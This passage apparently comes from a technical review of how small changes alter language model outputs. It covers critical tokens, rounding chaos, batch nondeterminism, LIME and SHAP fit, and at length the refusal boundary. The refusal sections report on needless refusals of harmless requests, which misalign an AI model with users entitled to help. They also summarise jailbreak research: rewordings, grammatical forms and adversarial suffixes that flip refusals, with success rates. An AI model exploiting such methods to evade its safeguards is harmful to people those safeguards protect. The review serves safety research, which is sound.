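To check that such tokens matter, Ko and colleagues took failed solutions and sampled new continuations from just before and just after the first cliff. For Llama 3.1 8B on school mathematics, 60% of the continuations from before the cliff succeeded, compared with 23% of those from after it. These continuations were independent of those used to identify the cliff, so the gap didn't come from selecting unusually bad samples.

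About 22% of all solutions contained at least one cliff, and a third of those still reached the correct answer. On one competition problem, Qwen3 4B's chance of success fell from 69% to 34% at one cliff and from 44% to 16% at another. The model also made an arithmetic error, separate from both cliffs. After it wrote "But wait" and corrected that error, its chance of success rose to 80%.

Ko and colleagues sort cliffs into three types. At a deterministic cliff, the model chose its top token, which had a probability above 99%. At an uncertain cliff, it also chose its top token, but that token had a lower probability. At a sampled-off cliff, it drew a less likely token.

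| Model | Share of cliffs: deterministic | Uncertain | Sampled-off | Sampled-off tokens among all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 47.9% | 34.4% | 17.7% | 3.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.0% | 25.2% | 52.8% | 4.8% |

Sampled-off tokens are heavily overrepresented among cliffs, so unlucky draws do cause failures. The deterministic cliffs are harder to believe. If the model chooses a token with probability q, its chance of success before that choice is

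q × chance after this token + (1 − q) × average chance after the other tokens

The chance of success can therefore fall by at most 1 − q. For a token with a probability above 99%, this is less than one percentage point, but the test requires a fall of at least 18 percentage points. So if the continuations use the same sampling rule as the original solution, deterministic cliffs can only be estimation errors.

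Such errors are expected when the test runs at every token. When the true chance of success stays at 50%, random variation between two samples of 64 produces a false cliff at about 0.3% of positions, or roughly one in 300 tokens. If false cliffs occur at each type of token in proportion to its frequency, they make up roughly two thirds of Qwen3 8B's cliffs and a third of Llama's. This would also explain why Ko and colleagues gained less accuracy from training models to avoid deterministic cliffs than from training on the other types. It casts doubt on their conclusion that failures become more deterministic as models grow.

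### Rounding errors

Even the same prompt can produce different answers under greedy decoding, because computers round, which makes a sum depend on the order of addition. In 64-bit arithmetic, for example, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Graphics processors add numbers in an order that depends on matrix sizes and the hardware, so the results of two runs can differ in their last digits.

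Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026), in *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, studied what happens to such tiny differences in Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS 20B. They shifted the prompt's embeddings by a chosen distance and measured how far the final hidden state moved. The response depended on the size of the shift:

- In the constant regime, the shift is too small to survive rounding, and the output stays identical to the last bit.
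- In the chaotic regime, the shift survives, but rounding errors dominate the response, which hardly depends on the shift's direction.
- In the signal-dominated regime, the shift is large enough to outweigh rounding, and the response depends on direction as the network's derivatives predict.

In 32-bit arithmetic, the constant regime typically ended at a shift of about 10⁻¹⁰, and a shift of 0.1 was well inside the signal-dominated regime. The boundaries between regimes move to larger shifts in less precise number formats and to smaller shifts in more precise ones.

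Islam and colleagues then moved the embeddings in many tiny steps. The median change in the output per step was exactly zero, but the mean slope, which is that change divided by the length of the step, was between about 260,000 and 8.8 million. Despite these steep slopes, the largest total movement they report for the hidden state is only 0.015.

The slopes are large because the steps are tiny. Suppose a computer rounds a result to the nearest multiple of 10⁻⁷. A step of 10⁻¹² usually changes nothing, but occasionally it crosses a rounding boundary and the result jumps by 10⁻⁷. The slope is then 10⁻⁷ / 10⁻¹² = 100,000, and the same jump over a step a tenth as long would give a slope of a million. Islam and colleagues' remedy supports this explanation. When they averaged 100 runs with slight added noise, their estimate of the slope in the steepest direction fell from above 900 to about 600,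 close to the 615 calculated from the network's derivatives.

Rounding can change the chosen token only where the top two tokens have nearly equal logits. Islam and colleagues constructed such a near-tie by shifting the embeddings of "The capital of France is", then tested a grid of about 40,000 points, all within about 10⁻⁸ of it. The grid split into about 800 separate patches, each with a single top token, and about 16% of neighboring points had different top tokens. Exact arithmetic would normally give two areas with a nearly straight border at this scale. In their tests on ordinary prompts, the average logit margin was between 0.5 and 1, and tiny shifts left that average unchanged to four digits in three of the four sets of prompts.

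*Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (Hahn, 2019) proves that replacing one input symbol other than the last changes the final activation by at most a constant divided by n, where n is the input's length. The constant can be enormous, because it grows exponentially with the number of layers and the size of the attention scores, but for a given model the limit shrinks as the input gets longer. The limit covers a single prediction, so it doesn't prevent a difference from spreading through later tokens. Islam and colleagues also say that Hahn proved the sensitivity of attention to grow exponentially with input length, which is nearly the opposite of the theorem.

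### When only the batch changes

Services usually process several users' requests in one batch. The batch's layout affects the order in which numbers are added, so a request can get a slightly different result depending on what else is in the batch. Jones (2026), in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, tested the effect of changing only this layout.

Most of these tests used an unusual kind of feedback. The model reads a fixed prompt followed by one vector and computes probabilities for the next token. The program averages all token embeddings, weighted by these probabilities, replaces the vector with that average, and then repeats the process. No token is ever chosen, and the text never gets longer. The loop either settles into a repeating cycle or keeps wandering, depending on the temperature and on a fixed vector added to the activations.

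Jones classifies the wandering loops as chaotic using the Lyapunov exponent, the rate λ in

distance after t steps ≈ starting distance × e^(λt)

A positive exponent means small differences grow exponentially. At λ = 0.3, a typical value for the chaotic loops in one of the tests, a rounding difference of 10⁻¹⁶ grows to 0.01 in about 107 steps.

In 64-bit arithmetic, changing the batch layout changed the most likely tokens in 173 of 192 chaotic loops of a 0.5-billion-parameter model, but in only 7 of 192 periodic loops. When Jones kept the matrix shapes fixed, repeated runs matched to the last bit, so the layout caused the differences. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format, almost all loops, including periodic ones, diverged within one or two steps.

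Jones also tested complete answers to school mathematics problems. One method was Soft Thinking, which feeds averaged embeddings back but lets the text grow. The others chose ordinary tokens:

| Method | Models | Final answers changed by the batch layout |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy step-by-step reasoning | Qwen2.5 7B | 2.3% |
| Soft Thinking | Qwen2.5 7B | 21% |
| Sampled reasoning | Three reasoning models | 10% to 22% |
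| Soft Thinking | The same three models | 15% to 29% |

The greedy decoding result is the most relevant to ordinary use. About 6 of the 256 answers changed, and the model solved 89% of the problems. With Soft Thinking, the same model solved at most 30%, which means many of its answers were already unstable.

In the reasoning models, nearly all changes occurred on problems where at least one run hit its length limit. When both runs finished, the layout changed 3 of 480 answers with Soft Thinking and none of 477 with sampled reasoning. This suggests that different reasoning can lead to the same answer, but the problems on which both runs finished are probably easier. With a higher limit, 17% of one model's sampled answers and 9% of its Soft Thinking answers still changed, so the rate for reasoning that runs to completion remains uncertain.

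### How far generation damps small differences

The noise test in *Entropy-informed Decoding* provides direct evidence of smoothness. It measured the change in the continuation's log-likelihood relative to the shift in next-token probabilities. The fitted ratio was 0.04, and 95% of the individual ratios were below about 1.5. So if the noise moves 10% of the probability from some tokens to others, the continuation's log-likelihood changes by about 0.004 according to the fit, and rarely by more than 0.15.

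After adding the noise, the test appears to rescore the same continuation instead of having the model write a new one. If so, it can't detect a switch to a different token, which can happen when two tokens are nearly tied, even if the log-likelihood hardly changes.

In *Chaos in reason*, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) added tiny random changes to the prompt's embeddings and tracked pairs of greedy answers as a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters generated them freely. In about 90% of pairs, both runs began with the same tokens, and the distance between their hidden states sometimes shrank. When the tokens later differed, the distance jumped.

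Choosing a token discards small differences. If two runs have slightly different probabilities but both choose "the", they append the same embedding. The disturbance survives only because later tokens can still attend to the altered prompt and to activations computed from it. Jaca and colleagues tested this by limiting how many recent tokens the model could attend to. The answers never diverged with a medium-sized window, because identical new tokens pushed the altered prompt out of it, but they eventually diverged with a window large enough to keep the prompt.

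A simple calculation shows what this implies for chain-of-thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning before answering. Suppose each step keeps a share c of the difference left by the previous step and adds b times the original disturbance δ, because it reads the prompt again. After many steps the difference settles at

b × δ / (1 − c)

With c = 0.5 and b = 0.1, the hidden difference falls from δ and settles at 0.2δ, so longer reasoning reduces the effect of a change in the prompt but never removes it. If later steps stop reading the prompt, b is zero and the difference disappears, as it did with the medium-sized window. This calculation applies only while both runs choose the same tokens. Each further step is another chance for two tokens to be nearly tied, so longer reasoning can make different wording more likely even as it shrinks the hidden difference.

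### Is this chaos?

Jaca and colleagues say their results show the hallmarks of chaos, and Islam and colleagues also use the word. In mathematics, a chaotic system stays within bounds while tiny differences between its states grow exponentially. But ordinary text generation has a fixed vocabulary and a limited context, so the number of possible texts is finite, and greedy decoding that never stopped would eventually repeat itself.

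A system with a finite number of states can still usefully be called chaotic. A weather simulation on a computer is one example, because its small errors grow at a steady rate over a wide range of sizes. The word "chaos" fits Jones's 64-bit loops for the same reason. Their differences grew from rounding error to about 1% of the state in roughly the time that the Lyapunov exponent predicts, and most of the chaotic loops that Jones followed for 100,000 steps never settled into a cycle.

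Ordinary generation lacks this steady growth. Two texts are either identical or at least one token apart, and the hidden difference between two runs can stay small or shrink until the runs produce different tokens. Jaca and colleagues found that exponential curves fit their data poorly and obtained no reliable Lyapunov exponent. They suggest counting the tokens two runs produce before they first differ.

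Ordinary generation is better described as branching than as chaos. Two ordinary answers separate where two candidates for the next token have nearly equal probability, and whether their conclusions differ depends on what the model writes after that point. For two chaotic loops, by contrast, a Lyapunov exponent predicts when they will separate.

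## The boundary between refusing and complying

Safety training teaches chat models to refuse harmful requests. A refusal and a helpful answer have little in common, so an edit to the prompt that turns one into the other looks like a large jump in behavior. This jump can happen even when the network's internal signals change gradually, because a signal can cross a threshold that changes the first few words of the reply, which then shape the rest.

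### A graded signal and the first words

Suppose a model gives each request a single score for how strongly it calls for refusal, and refuses when the score exceeds 5. If rewording a request changes its score by at most 0.3, rewording can change the model's decision on a request that scores 4.9, but not on one that scores 2 or 8.

Real models have a signal of roughly this kind. Earlier research linked refusal to a direction in the residual stream, and steering activations along it can switch refusals on or off. In *Mood Matters*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) looked for features in Gemma 2 2B that feed into this direction. They amplified one that responds to the grammatical form of a request rather than its content. The model then refused every harmful request it had previously answered, but only 49% to 66% of the harmless ones, depending on their form. Amplifying random features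 instead made it refuse 18% of those harmful requests. The gap between harmful and harmless requests is what one would expect if form and harmfulness both add to the same signal, because harmful requests would start closer to the threshold.

*HARC* (2026) finds separate directions for harmfulness and refusal in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, so a model can represent a request as harmful and still answer it. In Llama, the two directions diverge most in the late layers.

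The first few tokens of a reply are forking tokens that largely determine how it continues. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) compared safety-trained Llama and Gemma models with their base models. The next-token probabilities of the trained and base models differed most over the first few tokens of a reply and much less after that. When the base models had to start with a stock refusal phrase, they became nearly as safe as the trained ones, because text that begins with a refusal usually continues as one. *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability* (2025) likewise treats the opening tokens as signs of a state that influences the rest of the reply.

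Newer training methods affect text further into the reply. The method in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) suppressed unsafe text between the 20th and the 100th token about 2.7 times as strongly as a standard method. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that the model's internal signal of harm also persists past the opening. It inserted the marker that normally opens the model's turn at various points in harmful replies, and the hidden state at that marker revealed the harm more clearly the longer the reply was.

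### Moving the threshold or telling requests apart

A model that starts refusing more harmful requests may have become better at recognizing them, or it may simply refuse more of everything. Signal detection theory separates these two explanations. Let H be the share of unsafe requests that a model refuses and F the share of safe requests that it refuses. The function z turns a share into a position on a standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. Then

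d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × (z(H) + z(F))

The theory assumes that the signals of safe and unsafe requests follow two bell curves of equal width. The distance between their centers is d′, which measures how well the model distinguishes safe requests from unsafe ones. The threshold is c, and the model refuses more readily when c is lower.

| Case | d′ | c | Unsafe requests refused | Safe requests refused |
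|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2.4 | 0.55 | 74% | 4.0% |
| Lower threshold | 2.4 | 0.30 | 82% | 6.7% |
| Better discrimination | 3.4 | 0.55 | 87% | 1.2% |

Lowering the threshold catches more unsafe requests at the cost of more needless refusals, while better discrimination improves both figures.

Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, used these formulas to find out what changes with the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer places before the conversation. They gave 13 models the same requests under 72 system prompts, which stressed different priorities in more or less detail. The average threshold, shown in the table, was 0.55 with prompts that stressed answering and 0.30 with prompts that stressed refusing. All 13 models had a higher threshold with the prompts that stressed answering. Discrimination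 changed much less. The clearest difference between two groups of prompts was 2.46 against 2.25.

They also calculated how much variation each factor explains after accounting for the others. The priority that a prompt stressed explained 29% of this variation in the threshold but only 8% in discrimination. More detailed prompts lowered the threshold further, from 0.51 to 0.36, with no reliable effect on discrimination. The choice of model explained 91% of the variation in discrimination, so a developer who wants fewer errors of both kinds gains more from a better model than from a better system prompt.

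The scores of individual models are less certain. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a d′ of 4.08, GPT-6 Astra 3.14 and Claude Opus 5.5 2.88, but each score is based on only 28 to 30 requests. The analysis also counts a reply as a non-refusal if it declines but offers a safe alternative, so a model that often redirects users can seem worse at telling requests apart. A human rater agreed with the automated labels on only 69% of 105 replies from these three models, and most disagreements were about replies that declined but offered a safe alternative.

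### How often rewording flips a refusal

How often a refusal turns into an answer depends on whether one counts rewordings or requests. In *Prompt Injection Evaluations*, Heverin (2026) took about 65 requests that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, both now old models, had refused, and reworded each one 25 ways. GPT-4o fully or partially answered only 4.4% of the rewordings, and GPT-4.1 answered 5.3%. But GPT-4o answered at least one rewording for 28% of the requests, and GPT-4.1 did for 32%.

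If every rewording had the same independent chance of success, about 67% and 74% of the requests would have flipped. Fewer did, because the flips were concentrated in a minority of requests, for which about one rewording in six succeeded. The type of content requested mattered more than the style of rewording, with flip rates between 0% and 24%. Some rewordings softened the request by asking for less detail or a more abstract answer, so complying with them may have been appropriate.

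Random sampling can also flip a refusal without any rewording. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, ran 876 harmful prompts through four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, 20 times each at different temperatures. For 18% to 28% of the prompts, the reply switched at least once between refusal, partial answer and full answer. Even at temperature zero, this happened for 5% to 12% of prompts. Rounding differences can explain some of these changes, and the model that labeled the replies was also inconsistent. In Llama 3.1 8B, most changes involved requests whose harmfulness is debatable. Replies were unstable for 89% of copyright requests and for none of the self-harm requests.

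*Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (Gondil, 2026) tested newer commercial models on 300 requests, from clearly safe to clearly harmful, each worded three ways. Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 treated 87% to 89% of the requests consistently, compared with 75% for GPT-5.2.

| Models | What varied | Requests with at least one change |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 | 25 rewordings | 28% and 32% |
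| Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 | 3 wordings | 11% to 13% |
| GPT-5.2 | 3 wordings | 25% |
| Four small open models | Temperature and random seed only | 18% to 28% |

The rows cover different requests and models, so they can't be used to rank the models. They show that chance alone can produce changes on the same scale as rewording. Neither Heverin nor Gondil repeated the original wording to measure this variation, so their rates probably overstate the effect of wording.

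Gondil also argues that the boundary is sharp, because almost no request had a refusal rate between 40% and 60%. But that range had to be nearly empty, since three replies can only give a rate of 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. The five levels of harm that Gondil assigned to the requests provide better evidence. The refusal rate rose from 0.3% for "borderline" requests to 57% for "likely harmful" ones, although nobody knows how much the two levels differ in meaning.

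Klerings and colleagues report much larger effects. They rewrote 100 harmful requests in seven other grammatical forms and tested 16 models. The worst form for each model raised the share of requests that got a harmful answer by 15 to 71 percentage points. These figures are close to a worst case, because a request counts as answered if any of ten sampled replies is harmful. If each reply had a 10% chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful reply in ten would be 65%. For Gemma 2 2B, the increase was 60 points by this measure but 24 points with a single greedy reply.

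They trace the problem to safety training data in which one grammatical form dominates. More varied data cut the worst-case rate from 85% to 8%. They also argue that the models recognized harm equally well in every form. Their evidence is a probe, a simple classifier that reads the models' activations, which was right about 70% of the time for each form. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so a probe this weak could miss real differences.

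### Needless refusals

A model can also wrongly refuse harmless requests. In the grammatical form where Gemma 2 2B refused all 100 harmful requests, it also refused 25 of 100 similar harmless ones. In another form, it refused 76 harmful requests and 8 harmless ones. By the formulas above, c rises from about −1.0 to 0.3 from the first form to the second, so much of the change is a shift of the threshold. Discrimination also falls, from about 3.2 to 2.1.

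Recent models rarely refuse the harmless questions in older tests. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that they needlessly refused 0.4% to 2.8% of the questions in XSTest, an older test, but 15% to 45% of those in the harder FalseReject. Some refusals that users see come from a separate classifier rather than the language model. On another difficult set, a classifier blocked 17.4% of the prompts sent to Claude Opus 5, and the model itself refused a further 6.2%. A test of the whole service therefore mixes the classifier's boundary with the model's.

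*RefusalBench* (2026) tested models on prompts about biological research and found that they refused 20% of the benign ones. GPT-5.5 refused 58% of the benign prompts but 52% of the borderline ones. Moving the refusal threshold can't correct this, because a model whose signal ranked the prompts by risk would refuse at least as large a share of borderline prompts as benign ones at any threshold.

Two models with the same rate of needless refusals might still differ in how consistently they refuse. Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025), in *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, tested this on about 10,000 harmless prompts grouped into sets of paraphrases. Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B each refused about 4.65% of the prompts, but the "confusion rate" was 41% for Mistral and 0.4% for Qwen. This rate is the share of refused prompts that score at least 0.75 when compared with the five most similar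 accepted prompts.

The average scores were much closer, at 0.74 and 0.67, and the large gap arises because the cutoff lies just above Mistral's average. The score also rises when the two prompts differ more in their tokens and in how predictable they are to the model, so two nearly identical prompts with opposite outcomes would score close to zero, even though they are the clearest contradiction. The result therefore doesn't establish that Mistral's refusals are less consistent.

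Training can make a model better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, instead of only making it more or less likely to refuse. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) used pairs of requests that share a topic but differ in whether they are harmful. Needless refusals near the boundary fell sharply, while refusals of harmful requests stayed frequent. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) reduced needless refusals by training models on the reasons for refusing instead of stock refusal phrases.

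In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) trained Gemini 2.5 Flash to respond to an altered prompt as it does to the plain one, which made it less susceptible to irrelevant changes. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) also treats the loss of a refusal after a prompt is altered as a failure to ignore the request's surface form. Consistent decisions can still be wrong, however. A model that needlessly refuses the plain prompt learns from this training to refuse the variants as well.

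### The refusal cliff

Reasoning models write out their reasoning before they reply, so the opening words of the reply come late. Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, tracked a refusal signal through the reasoning. They trained a probe that reads a hidden state h and computes

refusal score = σ(w · h + b)

where σ is the sigmoid function, and training sets the weights w and the offset b. The 256 training examples combined refusals of harmful requests with ordinary replies from everyday conversations. The probe read the last layer's hidden state at the final token of each example, and it was right more than 95% of the time on held-out examples.

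Yin and colleagues then applied the probe at every position from the start of the prompt to the end of the reasoning. They found the cliff in models that often answered harmful requests, including versions of Qwen 7B and Llama 8B that DeepSeek had trained on the output of its larger R1 model. In these models, the score rose gradually to a plateau about as high as in safer models, then dropped abruptly at the last few tokens, the fixed markers that close the reasoning. Qwen3-Thinking and Phi, which refuse more reliably, showed little or no drop. In the models with a cliff, the drop was larger in deeper layers and smaller when the researchers cut the reasoning short.

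The refusal cliff occurs across positions in a single reasoning trace. The prompt stays the same throughout, so the cliff doesn't measure how a model responds to nearby prompts. A model could have a steep refusal cliff and still respond identically to every rewording of a prompt. The plateau before the drop is also unrelated to activation plateaus, which describe how a network responds when its activations change.

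Yin and colleagues interpret the plateau as an intention to refuse that the model later suppresses. But in the probe's training data, all the refusals answered harmful requests and all the other replies answered ordinary ones, so the probe may partly detect harmful content. The plateau would then show that the model recognizes the harm, not that it is about to refuse. The closing markers alone don't explain the drop, since the safer models also end their reasoning with such markers.

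The researchers found a small number of attention heads, the parallel parts of an attention layer, that lower the refusal score at the end of the reasoning. Disabling 3% of the heads brought the rate of harmful answers below 10%. They also propose a more practical repair, which selects the training examples with the largest drop:

misalignment score = plateau score − final score

| Safety training | Examples | Harmful answers, direct requests (Llama 8B / Qwen 7B) | Harmful answers, disguised requests (Llama 8B / Qwen 7B) |
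|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 0 | 32.0% / 31.2% | 19.0% / 38.0% |
| Examples with the largest drop | 700 | 5.0% / 3.0% | 6.0% / 6.0% |
| All examples | about 40,000 | 2.5% / 1.0% | 2.0% / 1.0% |

The 700 selected examples produce most of the improvement, but they leave two to six times as many harmful answers as the full set. Yin and colleagues compare their selection with keyword rules and a judge model, but not with 700 examples chosen at random, so it's unclear how much the selection contributes.

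### Where reasoning models decide

Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2026), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, measured outcomes directly instead of reading activations. Four open models wrote five reasoning traces for each of 2,446 harmful or borderline prompts, and then five replies after each trace. A judge model scored every reply from 0 for a refusal to 1 for full compliance. The table compares the standard deviation of these scores across all replies to a prompt with the standard deviation among replies that follow the same reasoning:

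| Model | All replies to a prompt | Replies after the same reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's Llama 8B | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| DeepSeek's Qwen 7B | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.045 | 0.003 |

Yamaguchi and colleagues conclude that the reasoning influences whether a model refuses. However, part of the reduction in standard deviation among replies that follow the same trace occurs because the groups are small. If 1 reply in 25 complies purely by chance, the standard deviation is about 0.20 across all replies but averages only 0.08 within groups of five. Prompts whose scores varied widely overall but hardly at all after any given trace are better evidence, because chance would almost never produce this pattern.

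To find where the outcome becomes fixed, they took 32 such prompts for each of two models. They kept the first sentence of a trace, then the first two, and so on, sampling ten new continuations each time. In DeepSeek's Llama 8B, the first sentence often settled the outcome. For one prompt, two openings with nearly the same meaning led to average scores of 0.98 and 0.00 over 15 continuations each. DeepSeek's Qwen 7B, which learned from the same larger model, responded to these openings in broadly the same way.

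In GPT-OSS 20B, the outcome settled more gradually during the reasoning. Its developer had trained it to reason about written safety policies, which may explain the difference, but the two models also differ in size. Because the researchers chose prompts where the reasoning mattered, the results don't show how often the first sentence decides the outcome in general.

These results also affect how to interpret the refusal cliff, since both studies tested DeepSeek's Llama 8B. If the first sentence already determines that the model will comply, a refusal score that stays high until the last few tokens can't be measuring the chance of a refusal. The probe may be detecting that the model recognizes harm, or the model may behave differently on the two sets of prompts. Applying the probe and the resampling method to the same traces would help distinguish these explanations.

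### Searching for the edit that flips a refusal

A model can refuse 95% of ordinary rewordings and still comply in the worst case, when someone searches for an exception. One way to search is to use an optimization procedure to find an adversarial suffix, a string that makes a refusal less likely. Heverin notes in a review of earlier research that such suffixes can work on many prompts and carry over to other models. This transfer suggests that the models are sensitive in some of the same directions.

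A successful suffix doesn't prove that any single token has an abrupt effect. Suppose a suffix of 20 tokens lowers the probability of refusal from 99% to 1%. If we add the tokens one at a time, at least one step must lower the probability by 4.9 percentage points or more, but no step has to lower it by much more than that.

The suffix shows how much the choice of edit matters. Suppose each of the 20 tokens moves the refusal signal up or down by 0.2, and the signal starts 3 above the threshold. With random tokens, most of these movements cancel out, leaving a total change of typically about 0.2 × √20, or 0.9. Only about one random string in 5,000 would bring the signal below the threshold. An optimized string whose tokens all push the signal down lowers it by 4, which makes the model comply. The worst-case sensitivity is much higher than the average, even though every token has an effect of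 the same size.

Tokens interact, so their effects don't simply add up. Adversarial suffixes often stop working when a few of their characters change, and some defenses exploit this weakness.

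## Explanations that fit a linear model around one input

Many popular tools for explaining a model's output assume that the effects of words add up, at least near one input. They fit a linear surrogate, which gives each word a weight and predicts the model's score for a shortened text by adding the weights of the words that remain. The weights show what each word contributes if the surrogate predicts the model's scores well, but they can mislead if it predicts them badly.

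### Deleting words at random

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced the best-known method of this kind, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). It needs only the model's scores, such as the probability that a review is positive. Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, describe the standard version for a text with d different words:

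1. Draw a random number s between 1 and d, pick s words at random, and delete every occurrence of them. Do this 5,000 times.
2. Run the model on each shortened text and record its score.
3. Give each text an importance that shrinks as more words are missing. If a share t of the words is missing, the importance is exp(−(1 − √(1 − t))² / (2ν²)), where the width ν is normally 0.25.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the score from which words are present, counting each squared error in proportion to the text's importance.

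LIME's neighborhood is larger than "local" suggests. A text missing a tenth of its words has an importance of 0.98, and one missing half has 0.50. Since every number of deletions is equally likely, about 80% of the total importance in a long text goes to versions missing more than a tenth of the words. LIME therefore requires the model to be roughly additive over large deletions, not just small edits.

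The result also depends on the width. Mardaoui and Garreau found a word whose weight was negative at a width of about 0.1 and positive above 0.2, and they know of no principled way to choose the width. Random sampling adds variation too. *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (2026) notes that LIME remains popular despite documented instability between runs. Mardaoui and Garreau prove that the weights stabilize with enough samples, but at the standard width their theorem requires more than 10⁶⁹ samples, ignoring constant factors. Far fewer may be enough in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that 5,000 are.

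LIME can still expose serious faults. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a classifier that distinguished posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. The explanation showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism.

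Ribeiro and colleagues also warned that a faithful linear explanation may not exist if the model is highly nonlinear around the input. They suggested measuring the fit and showing it to the user. The usual measure is R², the share of the variance in the model's scores that the surrogate reproduces. An R² of 1 means a perfect fit, 0 means the surrogate does no better than always predicting the average score, and a negative value means it does worse.

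### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. Let v(S) be the model's score when only the words in the set S remain, and let n be the number of words. The Shapley value of word i is

φᵢ = sum over all sets S without i of [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

This is the average change in the score from adding word i when the words are added one at a time in random order. The values for all the words always add up to the score of the full text minus the score of the empty text.

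*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) introduced SHAP, a widely used family of methods for estimating these values. It showed that they are the only additive explanation with three properties: the values add up correctly, a missing feature gets zero, and a feature's value never falls when the model changes to rely on it more. A text of 20 words has over a million subsets, so SHAP usually estimates the values by fitting a linear model to a sample of them. This resembles LIME but weights the samples differently. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) found that the choice of weights strongly affects how a method divides nonlinear effects among the features.

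The values are guaranteed to add up correctly only for the full text and the empty text. They need not predict the score of any text in between, including the text with a single word deleted.

### The "not bad" example

Suppose a sentiment model gives "not bad" a score of 0.5, "bad" a score of −1, and both "not" and the empty text a score of 0. Adding "not" to the empty text changes the score by 0, and adding it to "bad" raises the score by 1.5. The Shapley value of "not" is the average of these changes, 0.75. Adding "bad" to the empty text lowers the score by 1, and adding it to "not" raises the score by 0.5, so its Shapley value is −0.25.

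| Words kept | True score | Shapley prediction | Least-squares prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | −0.375 |
| "not" | 0 | 0.75 | 0.375 |
| "bad" | −1 | −0.25 | −0.625 |
| "not bad" | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| R² | | 0.05 | 0.53 |

The Shapley values correctly add up to 0.5. But they predict that deleting "bad" will raise the score from 0.5 to 0.75, when deleting it lowers the score to 0.

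The last column shows the best additive fit when all four texts count equally. It gives the two words the same weights as Shapley does, but starts from −0.375 instead of 0. It explains 53% of the variance, up from 5%, but gives the wrong score for "not bad" itself. No additive model can do better, because the other 47% comes from the interaction between the two words. A model with an interaction term fits perfectly by subtracting 1 if "bad" is present and adding 1.5 if both words are.

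### How well linear surrogates fit

Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, measured the fit of such surrogates on real models. They replaced random sets of words or sentences with a marker for unknown text and compared each surrogate's predictions with the model's actual scores. On movie reviews, the score came from DistilBERT, a small classifier. On two question-answering tasks, Llama 3.2 3B generated an answer, and the score measured how likely the model was to give that same answer after the deletions. The table gives the average R² for several input lengths, including results for SPEX, their own method, which models interactions:

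| Task | Length | LIME | SHAP | SPEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews | 8–15 words | 0.83 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Movie reviews | 128–255 words | 0.63 | −3.94 | 0.82 |
| Movie reviews | 1,024–2,047 words | 0.59 | −17.31 | 0.71 |
| Questions about a paragraph (DROP) | 32–63 words | 0.29 | −0.07 | 0.58 |
| Questions about a paragraph (DROP) | 512–1,023 words | 0.46 | −0.23 | 0.55 |
| Questions about several articles (HotpotQA) | 64–127 sentences | 0.53 | −0.31 | 0.63 |

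LIME left about half or more of the variance in the language model's answers unexplained. More samples may not help. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) found in *ProxySPEX* that the fit of a linear surrogate levels off as the number of samples grows, while a method that models interactions keeps improving.

Redundant evidence can explain SHAP's negative R² values. Suppose a review contains ten words, and its score is 1 if any of them is present and 0 if all are missing. Each word then has a Shapley value of 0.1. If half of the words are missing, the Shapley values predict 0.5, but the true score is still 1. Nearly all deletions leave the score unchanged, so there is almost no variance to explain, and the R² is about −280. Long reviews probably contain more redundant evidence, which would help explain why SHAP did so much worse on them. Errors in estimating the Shapley values may also contribute.

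The random deletions typically removed about half of the input, so these figures don't show how well the surrogates predict small edits. A surrogate could fit badly across all these deletions and still predict the effect of deleting one word, or the reverse.

Someone who only wants to know the effect of one edit can measure it directly, without fitting a surrogate. Rauba and colleagues do this by swapping tokens. In one of their examples, a model's legal advice depended on the name of the person involved, which should have been irrelevant. But testing one token at a time doesn't show how edits combine.

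Linear surrogates can also fit poorly when they describe a model's behavior in terms of broader features. *Feature-Based Explainability of Transformer Scoring Models* (2026) uses observable features of essays to predict the scores a transformer gave them. Small linear combinations of features fit only moderately well, while a random forest, which combines many decision trees, reached an R² of 0.81 to 0.95. The paper treats a good fit as a condition for interpreting a surrogate.

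### Why attention isn't additive

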